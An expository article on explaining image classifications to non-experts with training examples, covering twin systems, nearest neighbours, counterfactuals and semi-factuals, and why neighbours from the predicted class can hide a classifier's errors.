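# Explaining image classifications to non-experts with training examples, and why nearest neighbours can hide errors

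## How a classification is explained with training examples

An example-based explanation accounts for a classifier's answer by showing similar cases, usually from the classifier's training data. It is one of the standard methods of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the output of machine-learning systems understandable to their users.

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed explanations of this kind to 96 native English speakers living in the United States, the United Kingdom or Ireland. A typical screen showed a handwritten number from the Kannada script, which people use in the Indian state of Karnataka, and the label a computer program had given it. It also showed three similar handwritten symbols from the program's training data. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the label was right. The label was wrong for 9 of the 21 Kannada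 symbols, and the program's wrong labels were also shown with three similar symbols.

The program in this experiment is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here the digits. It learned to do this from training data, a large collection of correctly labelled images. The image to be classified is the query, and the class that the classifier assigns to it is the predicted class. A misclassification occurs when the predicted class differs from the true class.

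The classifier here is a neural network. Its layers turn an image step by step into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer works out the class from that list. A list of 128 numbers fixes a point in a space of 128 dimensions, so each image can be thought of as a point, with similar images close together. The model's decision boundary is the surface that separates points the network labels differently. There is also a true boundary, which competent readers of the script follow. A symbol is misclassified when the model's boundary places it in a different class from the true boundary. An ambiguous case lies close to a boundary, but the classifier may still label it correctly.

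### From the query to its neighbours

The usual way to find similar cases is a k-nearest-neighbour search. It computes the distance from the query to each training case, sorts the cases by distance and returns the *k* closest; on Ford and Keane's screens *k* was three. If $q_i$ and $t_i$ are the *i*-th numbers that describe the query and a training case, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance is

$$d(q,t)=\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-t_i)^2}$$

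Which neighbours are found depends on the numbers that go into the formula. A search over pixel values would return the same neighbours whatever network had produced the label. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that distances between raw inputs reveal more about the data than about the model. Distances between representations, the values a network computes from each image, also depend on the model. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compare a test input with the training data in this way at every layer of a network, and offer the neighbours as explanations.

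A plain distance between representations treats every number as equally important, but the network's last layer multiplies each number by a weight that differs from class to class. The method used in most of the studies of handwritten digits accounts for these weights. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, pair a network with a separate nearest-neighbour search over the same training data. The network classifies the image, and the search, its "twin", supplies the examples. In the simplest case, where a single layer of weights connects the representation to the output, the procedure is as follows.

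1. The network turns the query into features $x_1,\dots,x_n$ (the numbers of its representation) and computes a score for each class $y$, where $w_{i,y}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for that class and $b_y$ is a constant:

$$s_y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,w_{i,y}+b_y$$

2. The class with the highest score becomes the predicted class, $\hat{y}$.

3. The method multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class. The product is that feature's contribution to the answer:

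$$c_i=x_i\,w_{i,\hat{y}}$$

4. It does the same for every training case, using the weights of whichever class the network predicts for *that* case, and retrieves the training cases whose contributions lie closest to those of the query:

$$d(q,t)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(c_i(q)-c_i(t)\bigr)^2}$$

Many networks have further layers between the features and the output, so no single weight connects a feature to a class. For these networks, Kenny and Keane estimate each feature's contribution with DeepLIFT, which traces an output back through the network and divides it among the features.

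A small invented example shows the effect of the multiplication. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with weights (3, 0) for class A and (0, 2) for class B, and no constants. A query with features (2, 2) scores 6 for A and 4 for B, so the network predicts A, and the contributions are (6, 0). One training case, with features (1.5, 2.5), is only 0.7 from the query, but it scores 4.5 for A and 5 for B, so the network narrowly predicts B and the contributions are (0, 5). Another, with features (2, 0.5), is 1.5 from the query and scores 6 for A and 1 for B, so the network predicts A and the contributions are again (6, 0). A search on plain features returns the first case, but a search on contributions returns the second, because their distances from the query are now 7.8 and 0. The explanation therefore omits the near neighbour that the network assigns to the other class.

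Kenny and Keane consider this sorting by class a merit because it makes the twin behave like the network. They tested this by having the twin give each image the label of its nearest neighbour and counting how often that label matched the network's. Over five tests with images, the average agreement was 0.996 when the search used contributions and 0.849 when it used plain features. To keep the comparison clean, they had first removed the training cases that the network itself misclassified. The results show that the contributions capture how the network divides up the data, but not that a person learns anything from the neighbours, which Kenny and Keane leave to later user studies.

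Published accounts of the method differ on whether the search covers all classes. The 2019 version searches the whole training set, as its agreement test required, because neighbours drawn only from the predicted class would always agree with the network. The neighbours still come mostly from the predicted class, which Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, attribute to the weighting. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, extend the approach to parts of images. They begin with the 50 nearest training images and state no restriction by class. But Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, describe a 2021 implementation, COLE-HP, as retrieving candidates only from the predicted class, and their own method ranks only cases of that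 class. The difference will seldom change what a user sees except near the boundary between classes, where a search over all classes can, at least in principle, return a case with another label.

In Kenny and Keane's best-known example, their network mistook a handwritten "6" for a "0", and the three neighbours that the twin retrieved were all zeros that look like sixes. In a companion overview, *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, Keane and Kenny (2019) call the network's answer reasonable given its training examples. Anyone who can read digits can see from this display that the answer is wrong and how it came about. A person who had never seen a 6 or a 0 would see only four similar shapes and a label, and neighbours from one class cannot show where that class ends.

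### Prototypes, counterfactuals and semi-factuals

An explanation can also use examples other than nearest neighbours. A prototype is a typical or average member of a class. It does not depend on the query, so every symbol that the classifier calls a "4" would come with the same prototype of a 4. Ford and Keane showed their participants an average image of each class before the rating began, and their 2025 method builds a prototype from the median value of each pixel across all training images of the class. An average like this may not match any symbol that somebody wrote.

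A counterfactual example is a similar case with another label. Poché and colleagues define it as the closest case to the query on which the model gives a different answer. If $h(t)$ is the label that the model gives to case $t$, then

$$\mathrm{CF}(q)=\underset{t\,:\,h(t)\neq h(q)}{\arg\min}\; d(q,t)$$

When such a case comes from the training data, it also has an older name, the nearest unlike neighbour. Kenny and Keane give a "9" as the nearest unlike neighbour of a correctly classified "4". Comparing them makes a reader notice the top of the digit, where the 4 has a gap and the 9 has a connecting stroke. A contrasting example is any example from a class other than the predicted one, and the counterfactual is the contrasting example nearest to the query.

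A semi-factual example is a case that differs a good deal from the query and keeps its label. Poché and colleagues define it as the most distant case on which the model still gives the same answer:

$$\mathrm{SF}(q)=\underset{t\,:\,h(t)=h(q)}{\arg\max}\; d(q,t)$$

Read literally, the formula allows the distant case to lie in any direction, including directly away from the boundary, where it would say little about the limits of the class. Keane and colleagues ask for something more specific: a good semi-factual lies just short of the boundary, so that the user learns how much can change before the answer does. Their example is a farmer whose program predicts a grass yield of 23 tons for the coming week. A similar week two years ago, which yielded 22.5 tons, is the nearest neighbour. "With twice the fertiliser the yield would be 28 tons" is a counterfactual, and "even with twice the fertiliser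 the yield would still be 23 tons" is a semi-factual. (The last two are alternatives, of course; they cannot both hold for the same farm.)

Counterfactuals and semi-factuals can be real training cases or artificial ones. Keane and colleagues show an "8" that a network misclassified as a "3", next to a computer-generated variant that the network would have classified as an "8". Poché and colleagues limit their survey to real cases, arguing that generated images often look implausible.

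### The origin in case-based reasoning

Explaining answers with examples predates deep learning. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving the most similar past case, reusing its solution, revising that solution where necessary and retaining the result for later. Such a program can explain its answer by showing the case it came from. A twin system adds the retrieval step to a neural network, which has no such case to show. The retrieved neighbours justify the network's answer after the fact, but the network did not reach that answer by comparing the image with them.

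Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, trace the first true twins to 1999, when a group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology paired small networks with case retrieval. That same year, Rich Caruana and colleagues in Los Angeles proposed explaining a network's predictions of death from pneumonia with the most similar earlier patients, measuring similarity on the network's internal features. In the mid-2000s, researchers in Dublin sometimes used an *a fortiori* case instead of the nearest neighbour. Such a case lies closer to the boundary than the query does. Suppose a program judges that a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. An otherwise similar driver who drank less and was still over the limit supports that answer better than one who drank the same amount.

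The Dublin group called training cases "a powerful and convincing form of explanation", but for most of this history hardly anyone tested that claim. Keane and Kenny reviewed 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct twin systems, but fewer than five papers with an adequate test on users. They also note that these explanations work only if the user knows enough to relate the neighbours to the query.

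### Domain knowledge and AI knowledge

That condition concerns knowledge of the domain, the subject matter that the classifier sorts, not knowledge of AI. A machine-learning engineer who cannot read Kannada numerals is a non-expert when a classifier sorts them. Members of the public who take part in a study using MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten Arabic digits, may know nothing about classifiers, but Ford and Keane count them as experts because they have read such digits since childhood. The 349 participants whom Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested with MNIST digits in *Play MNIST For Me!* were therefore non-experts only in AI.

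Non-experts lack the expert's sense of which variations matter. Ford and Keane point to the digit 2, which some people write with a loop at the bottom and others without. A practised reader accepts both, and also knows that closing the upper curve would turn the figure into an 8. An English speaker shown variants of the Kannada numeral for three, *mūru*, cannot tell an unusual *mūru* from a different number that looks like it, and knowing more about how neural networks compute would not help.

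### The tasks in user studies

Researchers test example-based explanations with four main tasks, which measure different things. The "6" that Kenny and Keane's network misclassified as a "0" can illustrate how the tasks differ.

In a rating task, the participant sees the query, the classifier's answer and usually the examples, then rates how correct the answer seems. Ford and Keane used a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so a low number is the right response for the misread "6". The scale can register small shifts, which is useful, but these are easy to over-interpret. In experiments with MNIST digits, people who saw neighbours rated misclassifications as somewhat more correct but on the whole still recognised them as errors. Ford and Keane therefore also sorted the ratings into two groups, counting 4 or 5 as judging the answer right and 1 or 2 as judging it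 wrong. Ratings of how helpful an explanation is, or how far participants trust the system, are separate measures and can change even when participants' ability to spot the error does not.

In an accept-or-reject task, the participant either accepts the classifier's "0" or overrules it. Accepting it would be over-reliance, which means accepting a classifier's answer when it is wrong. The count also has to include responses to the classifier's correct answers, because someone who rejects everything never over-relies but gets no use out of the classifier.

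In the other two tasks, the participant gives a label. In one, the participant predicts the classifier's answer, which the researcher withholds. A prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong, so the correct response for this image is "0". In the other, the participant uses examples to label the image, and the correct response is its true class, "6".

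## What neighbouring examples can show about a decision boundary

Suppose each case has a single value between 0 and 10. Cases below 5.0 belong to class A and cases above 5.0 belong to class B, but a classifier has learned a boundary at 5.6. A query at 5.3 belongs to class B, but the classifier labels it A. The nearest training examples of class A are at 4.9, 4.7 and 4.4, and the nearest of class B is at 5.7. Since no training example falls between 4.9 and 5.7, the classifier can label all its training data correctly and still get this query wrong.

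The three nearest A examples show that class A reaches 4.9, but the boundary could still be at 5.0, 5.6 or 8. Adding the B example at 5.7 places the boundary between 4.9 and 5.7. The query is in the middle of that gap, 0.4 from the nearest example on either side. If the user has no reason to favour any position in the gap, the chance that the boundary lies above the query, making A the right label, is 0.4/0.8, or one half. The B example therefore reveals uncertainty that the A examples hid, but does not show which label is right.

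The stretch from 5.0 to 5.6 is what Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, call model error, the region where the model's boundary and the true one disagree. Whether examples help a user notice errors here depends on whether they are shown with their true labels or the classifier's. Another training example, at 5.4, might belong to B but be labelled A by the classifier. Shown with its true label, it is a B example only 0.1 from the query, and a careful user would now lean towards B. If the display uses the classifier's label instead, it becomes an A example on the far side of the query and seems to prove that A is right. This second display shows the model's boundary accurately but would mislead anyone who wanted to know the true one. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations derived from a model cannot improve a person's grasp of the true boundary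 unless the person has some intuition about the task.

### Why similar examples are weak evidence

Another query, at 4.8, belongs to class A, and the classifier labels it A. Its three nearest A examples are at 4.9, 4.7 and 4.4. The same three examples accompanied the wrong answer at 5.3, so the two explanations differ only in the query.

Bayes' rule gives the general form of the problem. Let *E* stand for the event that the explanation contains similar examples of the predicted class. Then

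$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{right})}{P(E\mid \text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

The first fraction on the right-hand side, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such examples appear when the classifier is right with how often they appear when it is wrong. If they appear equally often, the ratio is 1, and seeing them should not change the user's confidence. A search confined to the predicted class returns examples of that class whether or not the prediction is right, so their class membership has a ratio of 1. Only how closely they resemble the query can be informative, and a misclassified query near the boundary may resemble its neighbours quite closely.

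Published figures allow a rough estimate for searches that cover all classes. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared fourteen measures of similarity on images, text and tables. One test checked whether the training example ranked most similar belonged to the class the model predicted. The best measure passed for 99.6% of inputs on average. The paper does not report results separately for right and wrong answers, but the average still gives an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs. Even if the test failed only on wrong answers, 96% of the wrong answers would still have a top example from the predicted class. The likelihood ratio would then be at most 1/0.96, or about 1.04, so a user who was 90% confident before seeing such an example should be at most about 90.4% confident afterwards.

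Hanawa and colleagues treat failing this test as a defect in the measure. They argue that it makes no sense to explain that an image is a cat because a similar image was a dog, and that users who see such explanations may come to ignore a model that is right. Poché and colleagues also consider it confusing to show a similar example for which the model's prediction is different. This concern is reasonable when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the dog image may be the only sign of the error on the screen, and a measure that always passes the test will never select that image.

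### Neighbours from every class

When the search covers all classes, the two queries on the scale get different results, so agreement among the neighbours carries some information. For the query at 5.3, the examples at 4.9 and 5.7 are equally near and the one at 4.7 comes next, so the user sees two As and a B. For the query at 4.8, all three neighbours are As, and the nearest B is 0.9 away.

How much mixed labels among the neighbours should lower a user's confidence depends on the data. In a hypothetical example, a classifier is right 90% of the time, and the neighbours have mixed labels for 10% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for mixed labels is then 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, so the user's confidence should fall from 90% to 62% on seeing them. That is a large drop, but most of the answers with mixed labels are still right, because mixed labels indicate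 an ambiguous case and the classifier gets many of those right.

In practice, the neighbours' labels may rarely be mixed. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, took 1,000 test images from each of two collections, found the nearest training image at successive layers of a neural network, and counted how often its label matched the network's answer. Between the first and last layers, the match rate rose from 96.2% to 99.8% for MNIST digits and from 32.8% to 88.1% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At the last layer, the nearest neighbour's label therefore differed from the network's answer for about 2 in 1,000 digits and 119 in 1,000 photographs. Yadav and Chaudhuri recommend the last layer because it agrees best with the network, but using it also removes most of the mismatches that could warn a user of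 an error. They do not report whether the remaining mismatches coincide with the network's errors.

In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) discuss the same problem for programs that classify by a vote among neighbours. In one example, two stored cases with a similarity of 0.4 each count towards classifying a drinker as over the legal alcohol limit, and one case with a similarity of 0.75 counts towards under, so the vote is 0.8 to 0.75. They argue that an explanation that hides so close a vote is misleading and, in some domains, may be dangerous. They suggest retrieving examples for each of the closely competing outcomes. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Walsh and Cunningham (2006) describe another remedy. Their program for advising on bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, shows an estimate of its confidence next to the precedent cases.

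Showing the nearest unlike neighbour guarantees that the user sees an example from across the boundary, even when it is not among the *k* nearest cases. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used it to calculate how far to trust a nearest-neighbour classifier. The program compares a measure of confidence with a threshold set by the user to determine whether the decision is acceptable. A simple measure divides the distance to the nearest unlike neighbour by the distance to the nearest like one. This gives 0.4/0.4, or 1, for the query at 5.3 and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the query at 4.8. A threshold of 2 would withhold the answer for 5.3, which is wrong, and accept the answer for 4.8, which is right.

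Dasarathy's method gives the user a number. Showing the nearest unlike neighbour itself also lets the user see in which direction the other class lies. But every query has such a neighbour, so its presence is no more informative than the presence of similar examples from the predicted class. The useful information is how the query's distance to this neighbour compares with its distance to the nearest example from the predicted class, which a person who sees only images has to judge by eye.

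### Examples between the query and the boundary

The Dublin researchers' *a fortiori* cases come from the predicted class but lie closer to its boundary than the query does. In 2004 the group published a procedure for finding them, called explanation-oriented retrieval. After the classifier predicts a class, the procedure scores every stored case of that class for its usefulness as an explanation, using curves that a domain expert draws, one for each attribute and class. For a driver classified as over the limit, the alcohol curve gives high scores to drivers who drank less, though the scores decline gently for those who drank very much less, and low scores to drivers who drank more.

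Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred these cases to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. The preference is clear, but it comes from a very small sample and from someone who knew the domain.

Drawing the curves takes work, so Cummins and Bridge devised KLEOR, a family of methods that need only the similarity measure the classifier already uses. One version is called Global-Sim.

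1. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour. A refinement skips stray cases on the query's own side of the boundary.
2. It keeps the cases of the predicted class that are closer to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is.
3. Of these it returns the case closest to the nearest unlike neighbour.

Sim-Miss is a simpler version without step 2. Attr-Sim makes the step 2 comparison separately for each attribute and gives priority to the cases that satisfy it for the most attributes.

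Cummins and Bridge tested the methods on data from 127 people drinking in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005. The data included weight, gender, length of drinking, units of alcohol and latest meal, and a breathalyser supplied the true class. Thirty staff and students then compared pairs of explanations and chose the more convincing one. Each method's explanations appeared in 90 comparisons. Sim-Miss explanations were chosen 61 times, Attr-Sim 57, Global-Sim 36 and the expert's curves 14. However, every prediction in this experiment was correct. The experiment also left out queries for which a method had fallen back on the nearest neighbour, so it compared ways of choosing a marginal case but did not test whether marginal cases are more convincing than nearest neighbours.

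The numerical example suggests that such cases could provide evidence that a label is right, as well as convincing people. For the query at 4.8, Global-Sim returns the A example at 4.9. Class A therefore extends beyond the query, so the label A must be right. For the query at 5.3, no example passes step 2, because the A example at 4.9 is no closer to the query than the B example at 5.7. If the training labels are correct, no A example can lie between this query and the model's boundary at 5.6, because every case in that range belongs to class B. On a single scale with correct labels, an A example can therefore lie between the query and the boundary only if the answer A is right. Such an example has an infinite likelihood ratio, whereas the ratio for ordinary neighbours from the predicted class is close to 1.

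The published methods lose much of this advantage. When they find no suitable case, they return the nearest neighbour, which happened for 20% of queries with Sim-Miss, 24% with Attr-Sim and 41% with Global-Sim. A user who does not know about the substitution cannot learn from the fact that no suitable case was found. Sim-Miss, the version people found most convincing, would also choose the example at 4.9 for the misclassified query at 5.3, because it does not check whether the example lies on the right side.

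A harder limit is that the argument requires the user to know which way the boundary lies. Anyone can see that a driver who drank less is a more marginal case of being over the limit, but an English speaker cannot tell which of two Kannada symbols is the more marginal *mūru*. Also showing the nearest unlike neighbour would at least indicate a direction. The argument also assumes that the class continues without a break between the examples and the boundary. This may be false in a space of many dimensions, and Poché and colleagues warn that a line from a same-class example to one from another class can cross the boundary several times.

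No method has come out best in later comparisons. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (Aryal and Keane, 2024) tested eight ways of finding semi-factuals on seven tabular data sets. Semi-factuals are cases in the same class as the query that differ a good deal from it. Four of the methods used a case from another class as a guide, but this made no consistent difference to quality. KLEOR, in its Attr-Sim version, produced realistic cases that were seldom confusable with the other class. But it scored lowest for robustness on six of the seven data sets, so a small change in the query could lead to a very different example. None of the data were images, and Aryal and Keane describe the few existing user studies of semi-factuals as flawed in design.

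How far one feature can change before the label changes depends on the other features, which a single scale does not show. In their newer paper, *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) imagine a bank customer who received a $20,000 loan and could have borrowed $65,000. The larger loan is closer to rejection, but is still approved because of the customer's credit score. Among about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals from earlier methods, 89% showed this pattern, with one feature's influence weakening as another's grew. People preferred explanations that named the second feature, but this preference does not show that they could recognise a wrong answer.

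### Four sources of error

A classifier can go wrong on a query for quite different reasons, and neighbours are better at revealing some of these than others.

A nearest-neighbour search returns *k* cases even for an unusual query, however far away they are. Poché and colleagues note that these cases may be too far away to be relevant where training data are sparse. Users could notice this if a distance were shown next to each example, or if the examples clearly did not resemble the query. But an unusual query also tends to have unusual neighbours. Ford and Keane (2025) measured this on 50 correctly classified and 50 misclassified Kannada symbols, comparing ordinary nearest neighbours with their own method, which selects typical members of the predicted class. Ordinary neighbours lay on average 4.92 from the query and 5.55 from the prototype of the predicted class, while the typical examples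 lay 6.87 from the query and 4.14 from the prototype. With ordinary neighbours, the query and the examples therefore look alike, and the user cannot see how far they all are from a normal member of the class. Typical examples make this difference visible, but they also do so when a symbol in untidy handwriting has been classified correctly.

Alternatively, the classes may overlap, so that cases that look the same belong to different classes. Suppose that 30% of cases around 5.3 belong to A and 70% to B. No boundary can then classify every case correctly, and no example can settle the label of a particular query. Neighbours from all classes can show the proportions, but three neighbours give only a rough estimate. All three would be Bs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), which would make the case look clear. Neighbours from the predicted class alone would not show the overlap at all.

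Mislabelled training data do more damage because they corrupt both the classifier and the explanation. If someone recorded a B case at 5.25 as an A, it would become the nearest "A" example to the query at 5.3 and make the wrong answer look well supported. A domain expert may notice that the example is mislabelled, but a non-expert has to trust the label. Methods that look for marginal cases are especially likely to select mislabelled ones because, as Cummins and Bridge point out, these tend to lie at the fringes of their class, where the methods search. One can first delete cases whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours, but this may also remove cases that are correct but idiosyncratic.

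Influence functions may be better than neighbours for tracing an error back to faulty data. They estimate how much the model's loss on the query, a measure of its error, would change if a given training example were absent. According to *RelatIF* (2020), they tend to return examples that the model fits badly, often unusual or misclassified ones, and the same few tend to come up for quite different queries. Such examples are useful to a developer repairing the model but unsatisfying to a user who wants to understand one answer.

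Finally, the classifier may rely on features that a person cannot see or does not notice. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters when the model responds to the shape. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) likewise warns that neighbours can mislead when the measure of distance does not match human intuition. In an image task the user sees only pictures, without the scale that gave every position in the numerical example, and the pair that looks most alike may not be the closest pair for the model. Neighbours reveal less about this source of error than about the other three, because a label and three pictures do not show which feature brought the pictures together.

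### Whether the examples reflect the model's reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

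Hanawa and colleagues set a minimum standard for measures of similarity. For each measure, they ranked the training examples by relevance to a query, once with a trained network and once with a network whose weights were random. A measure fails if the two rankings agree, because it ignores what the network has learned. They added two tests of plausibility, the first of which is the predicted-class test described above. For the second, which used only correct predictions, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, retrained the model, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class as the query. The table below shows the results for five of the measures, with average success rates in the last two columns.

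| Measure of similarity | Depends on the trained model | Example from the predicted class | Example from the same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine similarity at the last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

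The best-performing measure compares gradients, the directions in which two cases would push the network's weights during training. The query's true class is unknown, so the calculation uses the predicted class. Hanawa and colleagues show for a simple linear model that this gives higher scores to training examples with the same label, so the high score in the third column partly results from how the measure works. Influence functions did badly because a few training examples with extremely large gradients ranked highest regardless of the query.

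Another approach is to remove the examples and see whether the answer changes. For 500 test images from each collection, Yadav and Chaudhuri removed the image's nearest neighbours from the training data, retrained the network from scratch and compared the two answers. With MNIST, the label changed for at most 1% of images. With CIFAR-10, it changed for 21.2% after they removed one neighbour and for 19.5% after they removed twenty. If the neighbours were responsible for the answer, removing twenty should change more labels than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the rest of the training data contain enough information to replace them. The similar rates for CIFAR-10 also suggest that much of the change may come from retraining itself, but they report no comparison in which they retrained the network on the complete data. Either way, the experiment gives little support to the claim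 that the network gave its answer *because of* these particular examples.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, ask instead how reliably an explanation goes with an answer. If two inputs receive the same explanation, the model should give them the same label. For a model *f* that explains input *x* with *e(x)*, they define consistency as the probability

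$$m^c(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

where *x′* is another input from the population on which the model will be used. On the numerical scale, let the explanation be the single nearest training example of either class, let the next B example after 5.7 lie at 6.1, and let inputs be spread evenly. The example at 5.7 then explains all inputs between 5.3 and 5.9. The classifier labels half of them A and half B, so the consistency is 0.5. The example at 4.9 explains all inputs between 4.8 and 5.3. The classifier labels every one of them A, so the consistency is a perfect 1, although three-fifths of these inputs really belong to class B. The measure concerns only the model's boundary, and a perfect score is no protection against error.

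Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that people cannot easily check a nearest-neighbour explanation, because they would need access to all the other examples to confirm that the one shown is the nearest. It would be easier to verify that an example falls within a fixed distance.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models, proposes a more practical criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. By that standard, the examples at 4.9 and 5.7 are useful for inputs outside the gap between them but not for inputs inside it, where all of this classifier's errors lie. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how different criteria rank the same explanations differently, so a good result on one criterion may not carry over to another.

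One way round the problem is to base the prediction directly on training examples. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) describes systems in which a nearest-neighbour vote, a decision tree or a set of clusters produces the prediction from the network's representations, so the training examples shown to the user are the ones that determined it. This makes the explanation faithful by design, but it does not correct a misplaced boundary. In the numerical example, the three nearest cases from either class are an A at 4.9, a B at 5.7 and an A at 4.7, so the query is labelled A by two votes to one.

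## What theory and research on categorisation predict for non-experts

Two people can look at the same three neighbours and only one of them notice an error, depending on what each already knows about the domain. Chen and colleagues have built a formal account of this dependence, and psychologists have studied how people learn the boundaries between classes for half a century. Little of the psychological research concerns classifiers, but it supports fairly definite predictions about how non-experts will use examples.

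### What an explanation can add to a person's knowledge

The framework of Chen and colleagues treats the true boundary and the model's boundary as functions. For any case $X$, $f(X)$ is the true class and $g(X)$ is the predicted class. A further function marks the classifier's errors:

$$z(X)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(X)\neq g(X)\\ 0 & \text{if } f(X)=g(X)\end{cases}$$

A person can only approximate these functions, and does so with the help of task-specific intuitions, $H$. For example, someone guessing whether a defendant will reoffend might have the intuition that older people reoffend less. $H$ can include false intuitions, but not general abilities such as telling colours apart.

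Chen and colleagues call a task emulation when people know $f$ perfectly, because the classifier is there to imitate human judgement, and discovery when they do not. These are the ends of a scale, and where a task falls on it depends on the person. Labelling Kannada numerals is emulation for a reader of the script and discovery for an English speaker. In an emulation task, anyone who sees the label knows at once whether it is wrong, so an explanation could help people to spot errors only in a discovery task.

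The central result is that, without help from $H$, it cannot do so there either. If the display hides the classifier's label, an explanation computed from $g$ can help a person work out what the label is. If the display shows the label, an explanation computed from $g$ alone cannot improve the person's grasp of $f$ or $z$ any further. The proof rests on one equation, in which $Y$ is the true class and $E$ the explanation:

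$$P(Y\mid X,g,E)=P(Y\mid X,g)$$

Anyone who had both the case and the whole model could compute the explanation, so it tells them nothing new about the true class. Chen and colleagues also assume that the label is the best answer the model can give, so the explanation cannot contain a hint of a better one. People without intuitions therefore do best to accept every answer, and their accuracy can at most equal the classifier's.

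Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with the sports category, but cannot judge whether the connection is right. A human reader can judge this and may also notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. Such suspicions can be wrong. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a useful sign that a review was fake, although it looks like an absurd one. Paid writers had produced the fake reviews for hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay seldom mention a particular street or neighbourhood.

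The proof treats the whole model as known, but a user typically sees one label. Although a network's confidence score comes from $g$ alone, it can warn this user of an error if low scores tend to accompany wrong answers. Whether they do depends on $f$, so somebody has to check scores against true labels. Chen and colleagues recommend including such facts about $f$ in the explanation, for instance by reporting how often the model was right on test cases in which "Chicago" was an important feature.

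### An experiment with and without intuitions

To see how intuitions affect people's responses, Chen and colleagues asked 242 adults in the United States to judge whether a person's annual income was above or below $50,000. Each participant saw eight profiles that gave only age and education, each with a prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered most. The researchers made up the predictions and highlights, without a real model, to agree or conflict with two common intuitions, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The features had their ordinary names for 136 participants, while the other 106 saw only "feature A" and "feature B", which left them little basis for an opinion.

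Participants who saw anonymous features agreed with 70.64% of the predictions, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the feature names. This gap is partly due to the study's design. Half of the predictions went against the two intuitions, so participants who held both had reason to reject about four of the eight. Seventy people in the named group held both, and they agreed with less than 26% of the predictions that conflicted with their expectations.

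A better test of the explanation compares profiles with the same predictions but different highlights. The same 70 people agreed with 90.71% of these predictions when the highlight fell on education and 83.57% when it fell on age. Changing the highlight therefore shifted agreement by about 7 percentage points, while changing the prediction shifted it by more than 60. People judged the answer mainly by whether it seemed right to them, and those who couldn't tell mostly agreed with it.

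The experiment did not use examples, and it measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it cannot show how often non-experts would accept a wrong label next to three similar images. It does give a reason to expect a high rate. However, people with almost no information still rejected nearly three in ten predictions, when under the theory they had no reason to reject any.

### Training examples carry information about the true boundary

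The result of Chen and colleagues applies to explanations derived from $g$ alone. A training example shown with its true label also provides a value of $f$, because a person who knew the domain assigned the label. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the training data and the model are not independent, but their theorems do not cover explanations that contain the data. The equation above can fail when an explanation includes a case $t$ together with $f(t)$. Even someone who knew the model completely would not know from it where the training cases lie or which of them the model gets wrong. The theorem therefore does not rule out that labelled neighbours help a non-expert recognise an error.

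How much they could help depends on how well the classifier fits its training data. If it labels every training case correctly, each example's true label matches the classifier's, and only the positions of the examples are new information. If it gets some wrong, a neighbour's true label can contradict the predicted class, as the B case at 5.4 does in the numerical example. This can happen even when the search is confined to cases that the network assigns to the predicted class, provided the display gives the true labels and nobody has removed the network's mistakes from the collection.

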